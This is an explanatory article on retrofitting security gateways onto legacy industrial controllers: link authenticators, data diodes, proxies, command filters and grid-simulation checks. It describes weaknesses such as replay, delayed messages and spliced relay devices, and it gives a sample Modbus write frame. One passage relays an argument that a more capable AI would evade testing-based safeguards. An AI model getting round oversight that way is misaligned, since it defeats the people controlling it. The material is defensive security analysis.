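# Security gateways for legacy industrial equipment: filtering commands, checking proofs, and how the gateways are bypassed

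## Legacy controllers and the idea of putting a guard in front of them

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid, or the motors of an assembly line. Much of this equipment is old, and much of it carries out any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. A security gateway is a separate device installed in the existing wiring in front of such equipment. It inspects traffic and can change or stop it without any changes to the machines at either end, so it is also called a "bump in the wire". Some gateways check only who sent a message. Others inspect the command, or test a whole control program before the controller receives it. For the most dangerous machines, some AI safety researchers want a device that requires a mathematical proof of safety before anything moves, which raises the question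 of whether a gateway could do that for equipment already in service.

### One command, from the screen to the valve

An operator at a chemical plant might open a tank's inlet valve by clicking on a human-machine interface, usually a screen showing a diagram of the plant. Software turns the click into a short message and sends it over the plant network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that runs the equipment around the tank. In a typical set-up, the message changes a value in the PLC's memory to record that the operator has requested "open", but does not itself move the valve.

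A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its control program and updates its outputs. Each pass is called a scan cycle and takes milliseconds. On the next pass, the program compares the operator's request with other inputs, such as the tank level or the position of the drain valve, and switches an output on if its logic allows. The output module, a card with electrical terminals, turns that into a voltage or current, and the valve opens. Valves, breakers, motor drives and other parts that act on the physical world are called actuators.

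*SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 133 papers on PLC security, explains that the scan time should stay constant, and that if it grows too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode. An owner therefore cannot casually load extra security software onto the controller, because the added work could stop the plant. The scan time also determines how often the PLC makes decisions. With a scan of 10 milliseconds, the PLC sets the state of the valve 100 times a second, while the operator may touch it twice a day.

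The engineering station is an ordinary computer on which engineers write the control program and upload it to the PLC. Whoever controls that computer can change what a click on "open" does. The safety instrumented system is a separate controller, with its own sensors and actuators, that detects when the process crosses preset limits and brings it to a safe state. Plants traditionally kept this system physically apart from everything else, but some modern designs let it communicate with the main control system, according to the 2023 guide to operational technology security from NIST, the US standards institute.

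### Why the controller accepts any well-formed message

The first PLC, the Modicon 084, appeared in 1968 as a replacement for panels of relays. Early PLCs communicated over serial cables or analogue signals, mostly with proprietary equipment on the same site, so anyone able to send a message was generally already in the plant. The protocols of that period were designed for these conditions. A typical message contains a device address, an operation code, a value and a checksum. The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise on the line, but any sender can compute a correct one, so it doesn't show where the message came from. The receiving device can check only whether the message is well formed.

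Owners then put the same protocols on ordinary networks. Hoffman (2020), in *Vulnerabilities on the Wire*, gives the example of Modbus TCP, a serial protocol adapted for internet-style networks. It leaves devices open to unauthenticated commands and to replay, where an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Newer controllers also have more network connections. Siemens's older S7-300 controller needed an add-on module for Ethernet, as López-Morales and colleagues point out, while the newer S7-1500 has up to four Ethernet ports.

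Secure versions of the common protocols exist, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, says they have been available for over two decades. In February 2026 CISA published the results of interviews with operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food about why they do not use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that the first reason was money: upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did, sometimes with licence fees on top. Operators also disliked having to manage cryptographic certificates. They worried, reasonably, that a certificate could expire unnoticed and cause the equipment to discard a critical safety message.

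Replacing the equipment outright is harder still. NIST lists the obstacles:

- Owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead, and many processes run continuously.
- Vendor and user both have to test a software update thoroughly, and the owner may have to revalidate the system afterwards.
- Support often comes from a single vendor, who may withdraw it if the owner installs someone else's security product.
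- Older devices may lack the memory and processing power for encryption or even password protection.

Industrial components last 10 to 15 years, often longer, and whole systems can pass 20. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with several other US agencies, warns that even a routine security scan could interrupt operation on many old systems. "Legacy device" here means equipment that can neither authenticate commands nor check proofs and can't practically be upgraded to do so.

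### Four places to stand

For such cases, NIST advises putting the missing protection somewhere else. If no anti-malware software exists for a given PLC, for instance, the owner can place a firewall in front of it that reads the contents of messages and blocks the malicious ones. CISA describes a related approach called wrapping, in which the old protocol stays and a gateway authenticates and secures the traffic between parts of the network. Help Net Security notes that wrapping does not protect traffic beyond the gateway. The old messages still travel unprotected over the legacy link, the wire between the gateway and the PLC.

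A gateway can stand at four points around the tank:

```
operator's screen --(link)--(command)--> PLC --> output module --(actuator)--> valve
engineering station --(program upload)--> PLC
```

A pair of devices on the link between the operator's screen and the PLC can authenticate traffic, so that the PLC's side accepts only messages that came from the screen unaltered. This is the least intrusive place for a guard, since the devices don't need any information about the valves. It doesn't help if an intruder has taken over the screen, because the malicious commands will also pass authentication.

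A command filter checks what each message would do and passes only what its rules allow. It might let a maintenance laptop read the tank level but not open the valve. Operators issue commands at human speed, so the filter usually has some time to check each one. However, it controls only which requests reach the PLC, and the PLC's program determines what happens to them after that.

That program arrives by a different route, from the engineering station, and a program verifier guards that route. Before a new program reaches the PLC, the verifier tests it against safety properties, which are precise statements of what must never happen, such as the inlet and drain valves being open together. The check can be slow because uploads are rare. It matters because one bad program governs every later scan. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, did its damage through altered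 PLC code.

The last position for a guard is between the controller and the actuator. It is the only one that still helps once an attacker controls the PLC, but it is also the most awkward, because a plain wire to a valve carries no messages, only a voltage or current with no sender or stated reason. A guard there would have to judge the signal against its own knowledge of the process on every scan. Some plants instead connect actuators over a shared digital network called a fieldbus, which does carry messages that a filter can read. The nearest thing to such a guard in common use is the safety instrumented system, which monitors the process instead of the commands and steps in when pressure or level goes too far. It is also a computer, though, and the Triton malware targeted that kind of controller.

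### Demanding a proof before the machine moves

None of these guards has to require a proof, and most rely on lists of permitted senders or commands. The stricter idea of requiring one comes from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which addresses AI that becomes more capable than the people overseeing it. It argues that such an AI would get around any safeguard based on testing or human judgement, but could not prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. The party that wants the action has to find the proof, and others need to trust only the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

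Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula helped develop in the 1990s, is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. A provable contract extends this idea to physical actions by having secure hardware check that an action complies with a formal specification before it takes place. The evidence of compliance can be a proof, a cryptographic signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Provably compliant hardware is any physical device whose operation is governed by such a contract.

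Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. Under their proposal, the plan would fail at several points, because neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drone would operate without a proof of safety. They want the same requirement for the chips that run AI, the factories that make those chips, and critical infrastructure generally.

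Safety rules for industrial equipment are easier to specify than those in Tegmark and Omohundro's own examples. "These two valves are never open together" takes one line, whereas nobody knows how to write a formal specification that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans. Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar point when they argue for starting now, because there is plenty to gain from properties that are easy to state. Checking commands to industrial equipment is harder, however. They answer the worry about speed by having the system remember which proofs it has already checked, so that each piece of code needs checking only once. That works for a control program but much less well for a command, because opening the inlet valve is safe when the tank is 40 per cent full and may not be at 95 per cent. A proof about a command therefore has to refer to the state of the plant, which means somebody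 has to trust the sensors, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the problems still to solve.

The larger difficulty is equipment already in service, which their proposal does not address. It is about devices that manufacturers would build with a checker inside. The PLC at the tank has no checker, may well lack the spare memory for one, and may stay in service for another decade. The obvious workaround is a proof gate, a gateway that contains the checker and passes an action only if it comes with a valid proof.

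But a proof gate gives a weaker guarantee than compliant hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the limits on compliant hardware to laws of physics, because the device is unable to break them. A PLC behind a proof gate can still break the rule, and the gate can only ensure that no message on the one connection it guards will make the PLC do so.

### The reference monitor conditions

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to plan for a malicious user with a legitimate account. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for an expert panel, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do before allowing it. He set three conditions for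 this mechanism, which apply almost unchanged to gateways.

The gateway must be tamper-proof, including its software, its rules and any keys it holds, because a checker that an attacker can alter can't be relied on.

The system must always invoke the guard. Anderson adds that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. At the tank, instructions can reach the PLC from the operator's screen, the engineering station, a physical panel with buttons, a memory card with new firmware, or a separate modem line that lets staff diagnose faults remotely. A gateway on one cable covers only one of these routes, and the others have to be as trustworthy as the gateway.

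Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson had little faith in the alternative of hiring skilled attackers to try to break in, because if they fail, the owner learns only that the system's security is unknown. His example of a design that breaks the rules is a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. A proof checker of a few hundred lines looks very good by this standard, but a commercial firewall with parsers for dozens of industrial protocols is probably too large to meet it.

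Anderson also wrote that if designers leave security out of a system at the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". A gateway is a retrofit, but the objection only partly applies to it, because Anderson was talking about patching large operating systems from the inside, while a gateway is a new device that its designers can keep small from the start. The objection applies more strongly to the plant around the gateway. Anderson's concept assumes that the system can identify its users, that the site is physically secure, and that the lines between users and system are properly protected. He thought the technology of 1972 could supply all three, but plants with legacy equipment often still lack them. The messages carry no identity, the cabinet may stand at an unstaffed pumping station hours from the nearest engineer, and the last stretch of cable is the unprotected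 legacy link.

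## Authenticating the link: inline encryptors and one-way connections

A water or power company often runs dozens of unstaffed sites from one control centre, over leased telephone lines or radio links that carry between a hundred and a few thousand bytes a second. Engineers call this arrangement SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Anyone who gets onto a link can send commands to the controller at the far end. Tsang and Smith (2008), in *YASIR*, put the expected life of much SCADA equipment at 20 to 50 years. The usual retrofit is a pair of boxes, one beside the control centre's computer and one beside the remote controller, which share a secret key and protect the link between them.

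### Adding a tag, and what it costs in time

The sending box feeds the message and the key into a keyed hash function, which produces a short string of bytes called a tag. Without the key, nobody can practically compute the right tag for an altered message. The receiving box repeats the calculation, compares its result with the tag that arrived, and strips the tag off before passing the message on, so the PLC gets the same bytes it always has. Both boxes also keep a counter and include it in the calculation, so a replayed message fails the check because its tag was computed with an old count.

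Most of these devices can also encrypt, but secrecy matters less than authentication on a control line. Solomakhin, Tsang and Smith (2010), in *High Security with Low Latency in Legacy SCADA Systems*, give the example of a dam, where anyone who can see the open floodgates can work out what the command was.

The difficulty is that checking a message delays it. A line running at 9,600 baud takes about a millisecond to send one byte (a "byte time"). The obvious design holds the whole message until the tag has arrived and passed the check, since nobody can recall a command once the PLC has it. If both boxes do this, they add 40 milliseconds to a typical 20-byte message and half a second to a 250-byte one. Some exchanges between protective devices inside a substation must finish within 10 milliseconds.

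### YASIR: release first, spoil the last byte

Tsang and Smith's device, whose name stands for "Yet Another SecurIty Retrofit", gets around this by using the checksum that the legacy device already verifies. The message changes form twice on its way:

```
from the control centre:  start | message and checksum | end
on the exposed line:      start | encrypted message and checksum | separator | tag | counter | end
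to the legacy device:     start | message and checksum | end
```

1. The sending box encrypts each byte as it arrives and forwards it at once, while keeping a running calculation of the tag.
2. After the last byte, it adds the 12-byte tag and a 4-byte counter.
3. The receiving box decrypts the bytes and relays them to the legacy device, but runs 14 byte times behind. Twelve of those allow for the tag and two for recognising the separator.
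4. By the time only the final byte is left to relay, the whole tag has arrived, and the box checks it.
5. If the tag is right, the box sends the final byte. If it is wrong, the box sends a different byte that makes the checksum fail, and the legacy device throws the frame away as if noise had corrupted it.

The sending box transmits the counter last to save time. The receiving box calculates with the next number in sequence, so it needs the transmitted counter only to resynchronize after a lost message. Some protocols state a frame's length in its header, which lets the receiving box spoil a bad frame by delivering it one byte short.

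YASIR relies on the legacy device to wait for the complete frame and discard a damaged one. This is a reasonable assumption, since most SCADA protocols have a checksum or a length check. But if a device acted on a frame without checking it, YASIR would deliver the forged command almost intact.

According to an analysis of the design, the sending box adds up to 4 byte times of delay and the receiving box up to 14, so the total is at most 18 however long the message is. At 9,600 baud this is about 19 milliseconds, too slow for the 10-millisecond exchanges, although a 20-byte message would take more than 10 milliseconds to cross such a line even without the boxes. At 115,200 baud the delay is under 2 milliseconds. Tsang and Smith also built a prototype from microcontroller boards, with an extra board in the middle of the line acting as the attacker. Once the boxes were in place, the remote unit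 stopped responding to forged commands.

Solomakhin and colleagues simulated YASIR on Modbus/ASCII, a version of the Modbus protocol that sends data as text characters, and found a delay of 16 byte times. They cut this to an average of 13.52 with a box that predicts the rest of a message from earlier traffic and starts sending before the whole message has arrived. If the prediction is wrong, the box sends a correction. The gain on a real line could be smaller, because the simulation assumed that prediction and encryption take no time and used traffic from a laboratory recording converted from another protocol.

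### The boxes YASIR was competing with

The idea of using the checksum came from AGA 12, a draft standard from the American Gas Association. One of its modes buffers a 16-byte block at each end, for a total delay of 32 byte times. If an attacker alters a block, decryption turns it into garbage, which will probably fail the legacy device's checksum. But garbage still passes a two-byte checksum about once in 65,536 attempts. Tsang and Smith describe this as 16 bits of security, compared with 80 for YASIR. AGA 12 also adds an authentication tag, but the controller already has the command by the time the box finds that the tag is wrong.

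In tests, AGA 12 boxes were slower than the design suggested. Hadley, Huston and Edgar (2007), in *AGA-12, Part 2 Performance Test Results*, measured products from two vendors at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. At 2,400 baud, the better-performing boxes added 416 milliseconds to a single request and its reply, compared with about 270 milliseconds for the design's delay of 32 byte times each way. At 19,200 baud they added 38 milliseconds. The mode that releases data early was no faster than the one that holds messages back, and the testers suspected that the vendors' code was the cause.

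Delay also adds up when a control centre polls its sites one after another. At 1,200 baud, the centre received only 38 per cent as much data with the boxes as without them. The standard came from the gas industry, which typically polls a site every 60 to 90 seconds, while electric utilities often make several requests every 2 to 4 seconds. One vendor's boxes also went out of service repeatedly and unpredictably, which cuts off communication with the site. Staff had to unplug the data cables before changing a setting.

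The same laboratory developed its own authenticator, the Secure SCADA Communications Protocol, which does hold messages back. Hadley and Huston (2007), in *Secure SCADA Communication Protocol Performance Test Results*, found that a pair of microcontroller boxes raised the average response time at 9,600 baud from 134 to 551 milliseconds, while a pair of industrial PCs raised it to 326. Little of the delay came from the cryptography. Most came from capturing, storing and resending each message, which YASIR's design largely avoids. The laboratory was testing its own protocol, but the results are unfavorable to it, so there is little reason to doubt them. According to the US Department of Energy, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), a maker of power-grid equipment, planned to release a commercial version in June 2010. SEL already sold a box that adds tags, but gave no upper limit on its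 delay and warned that it might not suit time-critical links.

### One-way connections

A site that only has to report data can use a data diode, a simpler device that physically carries signals in one direction and so removes the need to check incoming messages. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2021) describes the common construction: a fibre-optic link with the light receiver removed from the plant's end and the light transmitter removed from the outside end. An attacker who controls every computer on the outside still can't send a command through the diode, because no software setting can make light travel the other way.

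Diodes do well on Anderson's condition that a guard be simple enough to check. Many contain no firmware, and some have received the highest grade in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. But they usually need helper software, because ordinary network connections require replies. A program on the plant's side imitates the distant server and acknowledges each message, and a second program on the outside imitates the plant's device. The receiver cannot request a lost message again, so the sender adds redundant data for repairing errors. A bug in these programs could lose or corrupt outgoing data, but it would not open a path inwards.

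The same property makes a diode useless for the tank's inlet valve. The operator's "open" command has to travel towards the PLC, and an outward diode blocks all traffic in that direction. If the owner turned the diode around, commands would get in, including forged ones, but the operator would never see whether the valve had moved. Chan and Zhou assume that people will relay any instructions by other means, which is practical for a monthly adjustment but not for a valve that moves twice a day at a site an hour's drive away. Some designers have proposed diodes with an added return channel. Chan and Zhou doubt that such a device would keep its advantage over a firewall, and it's hard to see how it could, since the guarantee depends on having no return path.

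For sites that need traffic both ways, Chan and Zhou propose a "protection agent", a separate computer that listens on the cable shared by the site's controllers. The control centre sends every command twice, once over the old line and once over a separate authenticated channel. If the agent sees a command on the cable with no authenticated copy, it sends another command to reverse the effect. One agent covers a network of 30 or more controllers, each of which would otherwise need its own inline box. The agent also catches forged commands from a compromised controller on the same cable. In a bench test, it took an average of 46 milliseconds to issue the reversal, and 175 milliseconds to undo a mistaken reversal of a genuine command.

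The agent works only because the controllers accept its commands as readily as the attacker's. It also acts after the attacker's command has taken effect. Closing a breaker again doesn't undo a hospital's brief loss of power, and one wrong movement can damage some equipment.

### Proxies, and the last stretch of cable

Newer plants use Ethernet more than serial lines, and the equivalent product there is an authentication proxy. Rockwell Automation's *CIP Security Proxy* protects a single device that communicates over EtherNet/IP, a common factory protocol, but doesn't support the protocol's security features. The proxy has two ports facing the network and one facing the device. Automation World's *Device-Level Security for Legacy Equipment* (2021) explains that the proxy holds a digital certificate for the old device and performs a TLS handshake, the same exchange that secures web pages,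 with anything that tries to communicate with it. The two sides then agree on encryption keys.

The legacy link behind the proxy stays unprotected, so anyone who plugs a laptop into it can command the PLC directly. The gateway also authenticates and encrypts whatever arrives on its device-side port, so a false device on that port can reach the rest of the network under the old machine's identity.

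*Securing The Forgotten Link* (Kaniewski, Lohmiller and colleagues, 2025) assesses eleven ways of protecting the link without modifying the legacy device. Four are physical (cable locks, enclosures, seals and tamper sensors), six run on the gateway, and one is in-person inspection. Many old devices number their outgoing packets with a single counter, so the gateway can watch for breaks in the sequence, which may mean that a second device is sending packets. The gateway can also check whether the device's usual network services still respond, or request its serial number.

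None of these amounts to authentication, because an intruder who listens first can copy all the characteristics. Kaniewski and colleagues count a measure as reliable if an attacker can't get around it within seconds and without sophisticated tools. That standard is sensible for a busy factory floor but weak for an unstaffed pumping station, where an intruder may have all night. Their ratings are also expert judgements, not trial results.

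The hardest case is a device spliced into the link that relays all traffic but occasionally changes a value. The legacy device is still connected and answers every query correctly. A check on response times may pick up the extra delay, but normal variation can hide it, and the packet-number check can't detect a changed value inside a genuine packet. Kaniewski and colleagues conclude that owners can counter this attack only indirectly, by noticing the tampering needed to install the relaying device.

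They work through two examples. For a controller in a remote roadside cabinet, they choose the enclosure, a sensor on its door, an address filter and the identity request. For a factory's self-driving cart, whose controller can't tolerate extra traffic, they choose the address filter, an alarm when the cable loses its connection, and the packet-number check. None of these three measures prevents tampering, so the cart depends on the factory's walls and entry controls for that.

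### Replacing keys and algorithms over decades

Every pair of boxes has secret keys that somebody must renew for as long as the equipment lasts. Tsang and Smith suggest replacing the keys about once a day but leave the method to others. Solomakhin and colleagues also set key management aside, though they warn that it is easy to misconfigure or ignore. The AGA 12 documents similarly observe that poor policies and procedures compromise cryptographic systems more often than attacks on the cryptography do.

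Hadley and Huston describe two ways to change keys in the laboratory's own protocol. In the first, the boxes agree on a new key over the line using Diffie-Hellman, a standard technique for creating a shared secret by exchanging messages. This takes more processing than checking tags. In the second, both boxes are loaded in advance with a long list of random keys and change keys by reading the next entry. Three megabytes hold enough for a new key every hour for ten years. The drawback is that the box in the roadside cabinet then contains every key the site will use for the next decade, so the list's security depends on the cabinet's.

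YASIR uses SHA-1, a hash function that was standard in 2008 but that engineers now avoid in new designs. A newer hash cut to the same 12 bytes would add no delay, because the delay depends on the length of the tag and not on the function that produces it. A 16-byte tag would add 4 byte times. Public-key methods face a larger change, since a big enough quantum computer would break Diffie-Hellman and the certificates that most TLS connections use today. Keyed hashes would hold up much better, so the crude list of stored keys may remain secure longer than public-key methods. A proxy that depends on certificates also brings back the problem, which operators described to CISA, of certificates expiring unnoticed.

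With a gateway, the owner can replace the cryptography without revalidating the PLC's program, because the cryptography never runs on the PLC. But both ends of a link have to change together. Hadley and colleagues could not test the two vendors' AGA 12 boxes against each other, because each vendor had built to a different draft of the standard.

*Modular Over-the-Wire Configurable Security for Long-Lived Critical Infrastructure Monitoring Systems* proposes software modules for encryption and authentication that operators can add or replace over the network while the system runs. For hundreds of remote sites, this is more practical than sending technicians. But an attacker who could change the security software remotely would violate Anderson's tamper-proof condition, so the update mechanism needs at least as much protection as the commands. If that mechanism depends on the algorithm that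 has just failed, the owner will have to send technicians anyway.

### Who sent it, and whether it is safe

Tsang and Smith's boxes guarantee that the receiving side accepts a message only if it entered the paired box at the other end and no later message has already arrived. The guarantee doesn't cover what the message does to valves or tank levels, so an operator's mistake or a command from a hijacked screen can still get through. Tsang and Smith do allow for insiders, but only in the sense that someone who can feed messages into one box and watch what comes out of the other still can't learn to forge messages on the line.

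The guarantee about order also leaves a gap, because it rules out old messages that arrive after newer ones but doesn't limit how late a message may be. Suppose the operator sends "open" when the tank is 40 per cent full, and someone in control of the line holds that message, and everything after it, until the tank reaches 95 per cent. The tag is still correct and the counter is still the next one expected, so the box passes the command. The operator would probably have noticed by then that the line had gone quiet. The laboratory's protocol includes the time, to the second, in each tag calculation, which would let a receiver with a good clock reject the stale message. That receiver would still accept a new "open" sent from the right screen at 95 per cent.

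## Filtering commands by what they say

A command filter could refuse an "open" command that arrives when the tank is nearly full, but messages in the older protocols contain very little information for it to check.

### Inside a "write register" message

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still one of the most widely used industrial protocols. A PLC that uses it makes its memory available as numbered coils, which are on or off, and numbered registers, which each hold a 16-bit number. In 2020 Balduzzi, Bongiorni and colleagues, in *Lost in Translation*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, gave as an example the message that sets a motor to 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Suppose the motor drives a pump that feeds the tank, and the operator wants 1,400 rpm instead. On an Ethernet network, the screen sends twelve bytes, written here in hexadecimal:

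```
transaction  protocol  length  unit  function  register  value
00 01        00 00     00 06   01    06        00 04     05 78
```

The transaction number lets the screen match the reply to its request, and the protocol number is always zero for Modbus. The length is the number of bytes that follow, here six. The unit number identifies one device where several share a line. Function 6 means "write one register", and the last two fields give the register (number 4) and the new value (0578, or 1,400 in decimal).

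A filter can make a maintenance laptop read-only by checking just the function byte, because codes 1 to 4 read and codes 5, 6, 15 and 16 write. A speed limit on register 4 has to cover codes 6 and 16, because code 16 writes several registers at once and can change register 4 too.

As in other old protocols, no field identifies the sender. The filter has to infer this from the packet's source address, which another computer on the same network can often fake, or from an authenticated link of the kind Tsang and Smith built.

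The message also doesn't show that register 4 is a motor speed. Whoever writes the rules has to get the register's meaning and scale from the PLC's configuration. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a register holds 2000 to represent 200.0 degrees. If the drive also stored its speed in tenths, a rule with a limit of 1,500 would stop the pump from running above 150 rpm.

### From who may write to what the plant is doing

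The simplest rule lists which devices may send write commands, for instance only the operator's screen. It stops a laptop plugged into the plant network from, for example, running a pump's drive above its 1,500 rpm limit, but it doesn't stop a hijacked screen from doing so. A register rule then limits which registers each device may change. The operator has to set the pump's speed but has little reason to change the temperature at which the PLC raises an alarm, so the filter can accept writes to the register that holds that temperature only from the engineering station.

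A range rule checks whether the value in a command is within set limits. For example, it passes a request for 1,400 rpm and rejects one for 1,800. This takes little computation, because the filter makes one comparison and keeps no record of earlier commands. It blocks the crudest kind of sabotage.

An attacker who knows the range limit could still do damage within it. Swinging the pump between 1,400 and 200 rpm every minute could wear out the machinery and send surges down the pipe. To catch this, the filter also needs a rate rule, such as a maximum change of 100 rpm per minute. It would then refuse the first swing, which changes the speed by 1,200 rpm.

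A rate rule requires a clock and a record of past values, and is easy to write badly. If the filter only compares each request with the previous one, fifteen requests that each add 100 rpm, sent within a second, take the pump from rest to full speed, so the limit has to apply to the total change over the past minute. Even then, an attacker can swing the pump between 200 and 1,400 rpm over 24 minutes, and the owner has to decide whether that is harmful.

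A state rule compares the request with what the rest of the plant is doing. Running the pump at 1,400 rpm is fine with the inlet valve open and may destroy the pump with the valve shut. If the pump has been running at a steady 1,350 rpm, the rules give these results:

| Request | Range: at most 1,500 rpm | Rate: at most 100 rpm per minute | State: inlet valve open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 rpm, valve open | pass | pass | pass |
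| 1,800 rpm, valve open | refuse | refuse | pass |
| 200 rpm, valve open | pass | refuse | pass |
| 1,400 rpm, valve shut | pass | pass | refuse |

The state rule has to cover the valve as well as the pump. If the filter applies it only to speed requests, an attacker can start the pump with the valve open and then close the valve with a command the filter allows. If somebody shuts the valve by hand, no message passes through the filter.

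### When refusing is the dangerous choice

A refused command leaves the plant as it was, which isn't always safe. Under the rate rule above, an operator who smells burning needs 14 minutes to stop the pump from 1,400 rpm. The owner could exempt reductions in speed and limit how often the pump may restart. An attacker could then still stop the pump once, which may be enough to cause harm if the pump supplies cooling water.

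*Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* (McLaughlin, 2013) treats this as one of two basic problems. The other is how to write rules for machines whose safe use depends on their mechanical limits and on what nearby devices are doing. Its mechanism, C2, sits between the controller and the machinery and includes measures to keep the refusal of a legitimate but slightly wrong operation from causing unsafe behaviour.

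In tests on six representative control systems, the checks added less than 3.5 per cent overhead and introduced no new unsafe behaviour. That overhead looks acceptable for most plants. The safety result is harder to generalise, because whether it is safe to refuse a command depends on the process, and six systems can't cover many processes.

### A filter that rebuilds every message

Badrignans, Danjean and colleagues, in *Security Architecture for Point-to-Point Splitting Protocols*, describe a box that combines features of a firewall and a data diode. It contains three separate processors. The two outer ones, called hatches, each face one network, and the core between them holds the rules.

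1. The hatch that receives a message extracts its content: whether it is a read or a write, which variable it concerns, the value and the time.
2. The hatch passes this content to the core in a simple internal language.
3. The core checks the request against its rules.
4. If the request passes, the other hatch writes a new message from scratch and sends it on.

A malformed packet can't cross, because only the extracted content reaches the other side. An intruder who takes over the outer hatch still has to get each request past the core. The designers can also leave a command out of the internal language. If the language has no way to express "delete", for example, nobody can delete a file through the box.

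The rules cover which protocols may pass, which devices may communicate, which variables each client may use, and whether it may read or write them. State rules come on top, such as "The furnace should not start if the door is open". The core keeps a copy of the relevant variables as messages carry them past. It also evaluates every kind of test in constant time, so the designers can calculate the longest possible check in advance:

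$$T = \sum_i \tau_i n_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the time for one test of type $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of times that test appears in the rules. This guarantee is useful for a device on a control line, although Badrignans and colleagues give the formula without measured times.

The main weakness of the state rules is that the core's copies can be out of date. If no message has included the inlet valve's state for an hour, the core's value is an hour old. Badrignans and colleagues handle this with three-valued logic, in which a test can be true, false or unknown, and the owner sets a default policy for unknown cases. Refusing commands in those cases lets anyone who can interrupt the readings block the operator, while accepting them lets the same person switch off the safety rule.

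The core checks the rules in order and stops at an "accept" rule, so a carelessly placed exception lets the requests it matches skip every rule below it. A request that reaches the end of the list without being refused also passes, which is the opposite of the usual advice for firewalls. The box can detect some contradictions in the rules, such as a read-only variable that one client may overwrite, but it does not warn the owner about a missing rule.

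### One server for a whole substation

Putting a separate box in front of every device is expensive. *vBump* (Tippenhauer, Chen and colleagues, 2021) puts the average price of a box at about 2,000 US dollars, and a large electrical substation may have a few hundred devices. Many of these devices broadcast their status to each other over the local network using a protocol called GOOSE, and that traffic doesn't pass through a firewall at the substation's entrance. Even a box in front of each device can't verify which machine sent a broadcast, because a compromised machine can put another machine's address on it.

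vBump replaces the boxes with one central server. It relies on virtual networks, a feature of most managed industrial switches that divides one physical network into several separate ones. vBump gives each device a virtual network of its own, so everything a device sends has to go through the server, which forwards it only to permitted recipients. The wiring and the devices' settings stay the same.

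Tippenhauer and colleagues installed it on a test power grid in Singapore. It handled 150 megabits per second without losing a message, with a one-way delay of about a millisecond. For short messages, which are typical of GOOSE, the median one-way delay was about 0.35 milliseconds with four switches between the devices and the server. The strictest delay limit they found for substation equipment was 2 milliseconds.

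As built, vBump filters only by sender and recipient, with a control program of fewer than 100 lines. It does this better than most filters because the server identifies a device by its switch port, not by an address the device supplies. Content checks have only been proposed. For instance, the server could block a status message that contradicts measurements from other devices.

These checks would probably be fast enough for modern Ethernet. Tippenhauer and colleagues timed the decoding of a GOOSE message at 17 microseconds and estimate that checking its content against rules would bring the total to 20 to 30 microseconds. Somebody still has to write the rules for hundreds of devices, although substations built to the IEC 61850 standard at least have configuration files that list which devices should communicate with each other. The design also assumes that nobody compromises the server.

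### Calculating the effect of a command first

On a power grid, fixed limits don't work well for the most important commands. Opening the breaker on one transmission line is routine when other lines can carry its power. On a hot afternoon, the same command may overload neighbouring lines, whose breakers then open and shift the load onto other lines. Range and rate rules can't distinguish the two cases because the messages are identical.

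Lin, Slagell and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks*, therefore calculate what the grid would look like after the command. Their system monitors the control network, picks out the commands, and extracts details such as which breaker to open. It then solves the equations that engineers use to plan the grid. For each substation $i$, the power balance is:

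$$P^{g}_i - P^{l}_i = \sum_k V_i V_k \left( G_{ik}\cos(\theta_i - \theta_k) + B_{ik}\sin(\theta_i - \theta_k) \right)$$

The left side is the power generated at the substation minus the power consumed there. The right side adds up the power flowing out to every other substation $k$. $V$ and $\theta$ are the size and phase angle of the voltage at each end, and $G$ and $B$ describe the electrical properties of the line between them. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Opening a line changes $G$ and $B$, and solving the equations again gives the new flow on every remaining line. If any flow exceeds its line's limit, the system treats the command as an attack.

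The equations have no direct solution, so a computer approximates the answer in repeated steps. Lin and colleagues save time by adjusting the number of steps to each command. They tested the method on model grids with between 24 and 2,736 nodes, where opening three lines could push a grid into an unsafe state. On the largest grid the check took 200 milliseconds, with about 0.78 per cent false positives and 0.01 per cent false negatives. If the false-positive rate were the same at a control centre that sends 1,000 switching commands a year, staff would get about eight false alarms a year.

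This system detects bad commands rather than blocking them, so each command reaches the breaker while the calculation runs. If the result is bad, the system reverses the action, as Chan and Zhou's protection agent does, using a function that protective relays already have for reconnecting a line after a fault. A gateway could instead hold each command for 200 milliseconds. An operator would hardly notice the delay, but it is far too long for the automatic messages between protective devices.

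The calculation covers only the steady state the grid settles into, so it could miss a command that does its damage in the seconds before, for example by disturbing the generators' speed. It also relies on measurements from the same network. Lin and colleagues note that attackers can falsify these measurements to hide the grid's real state.

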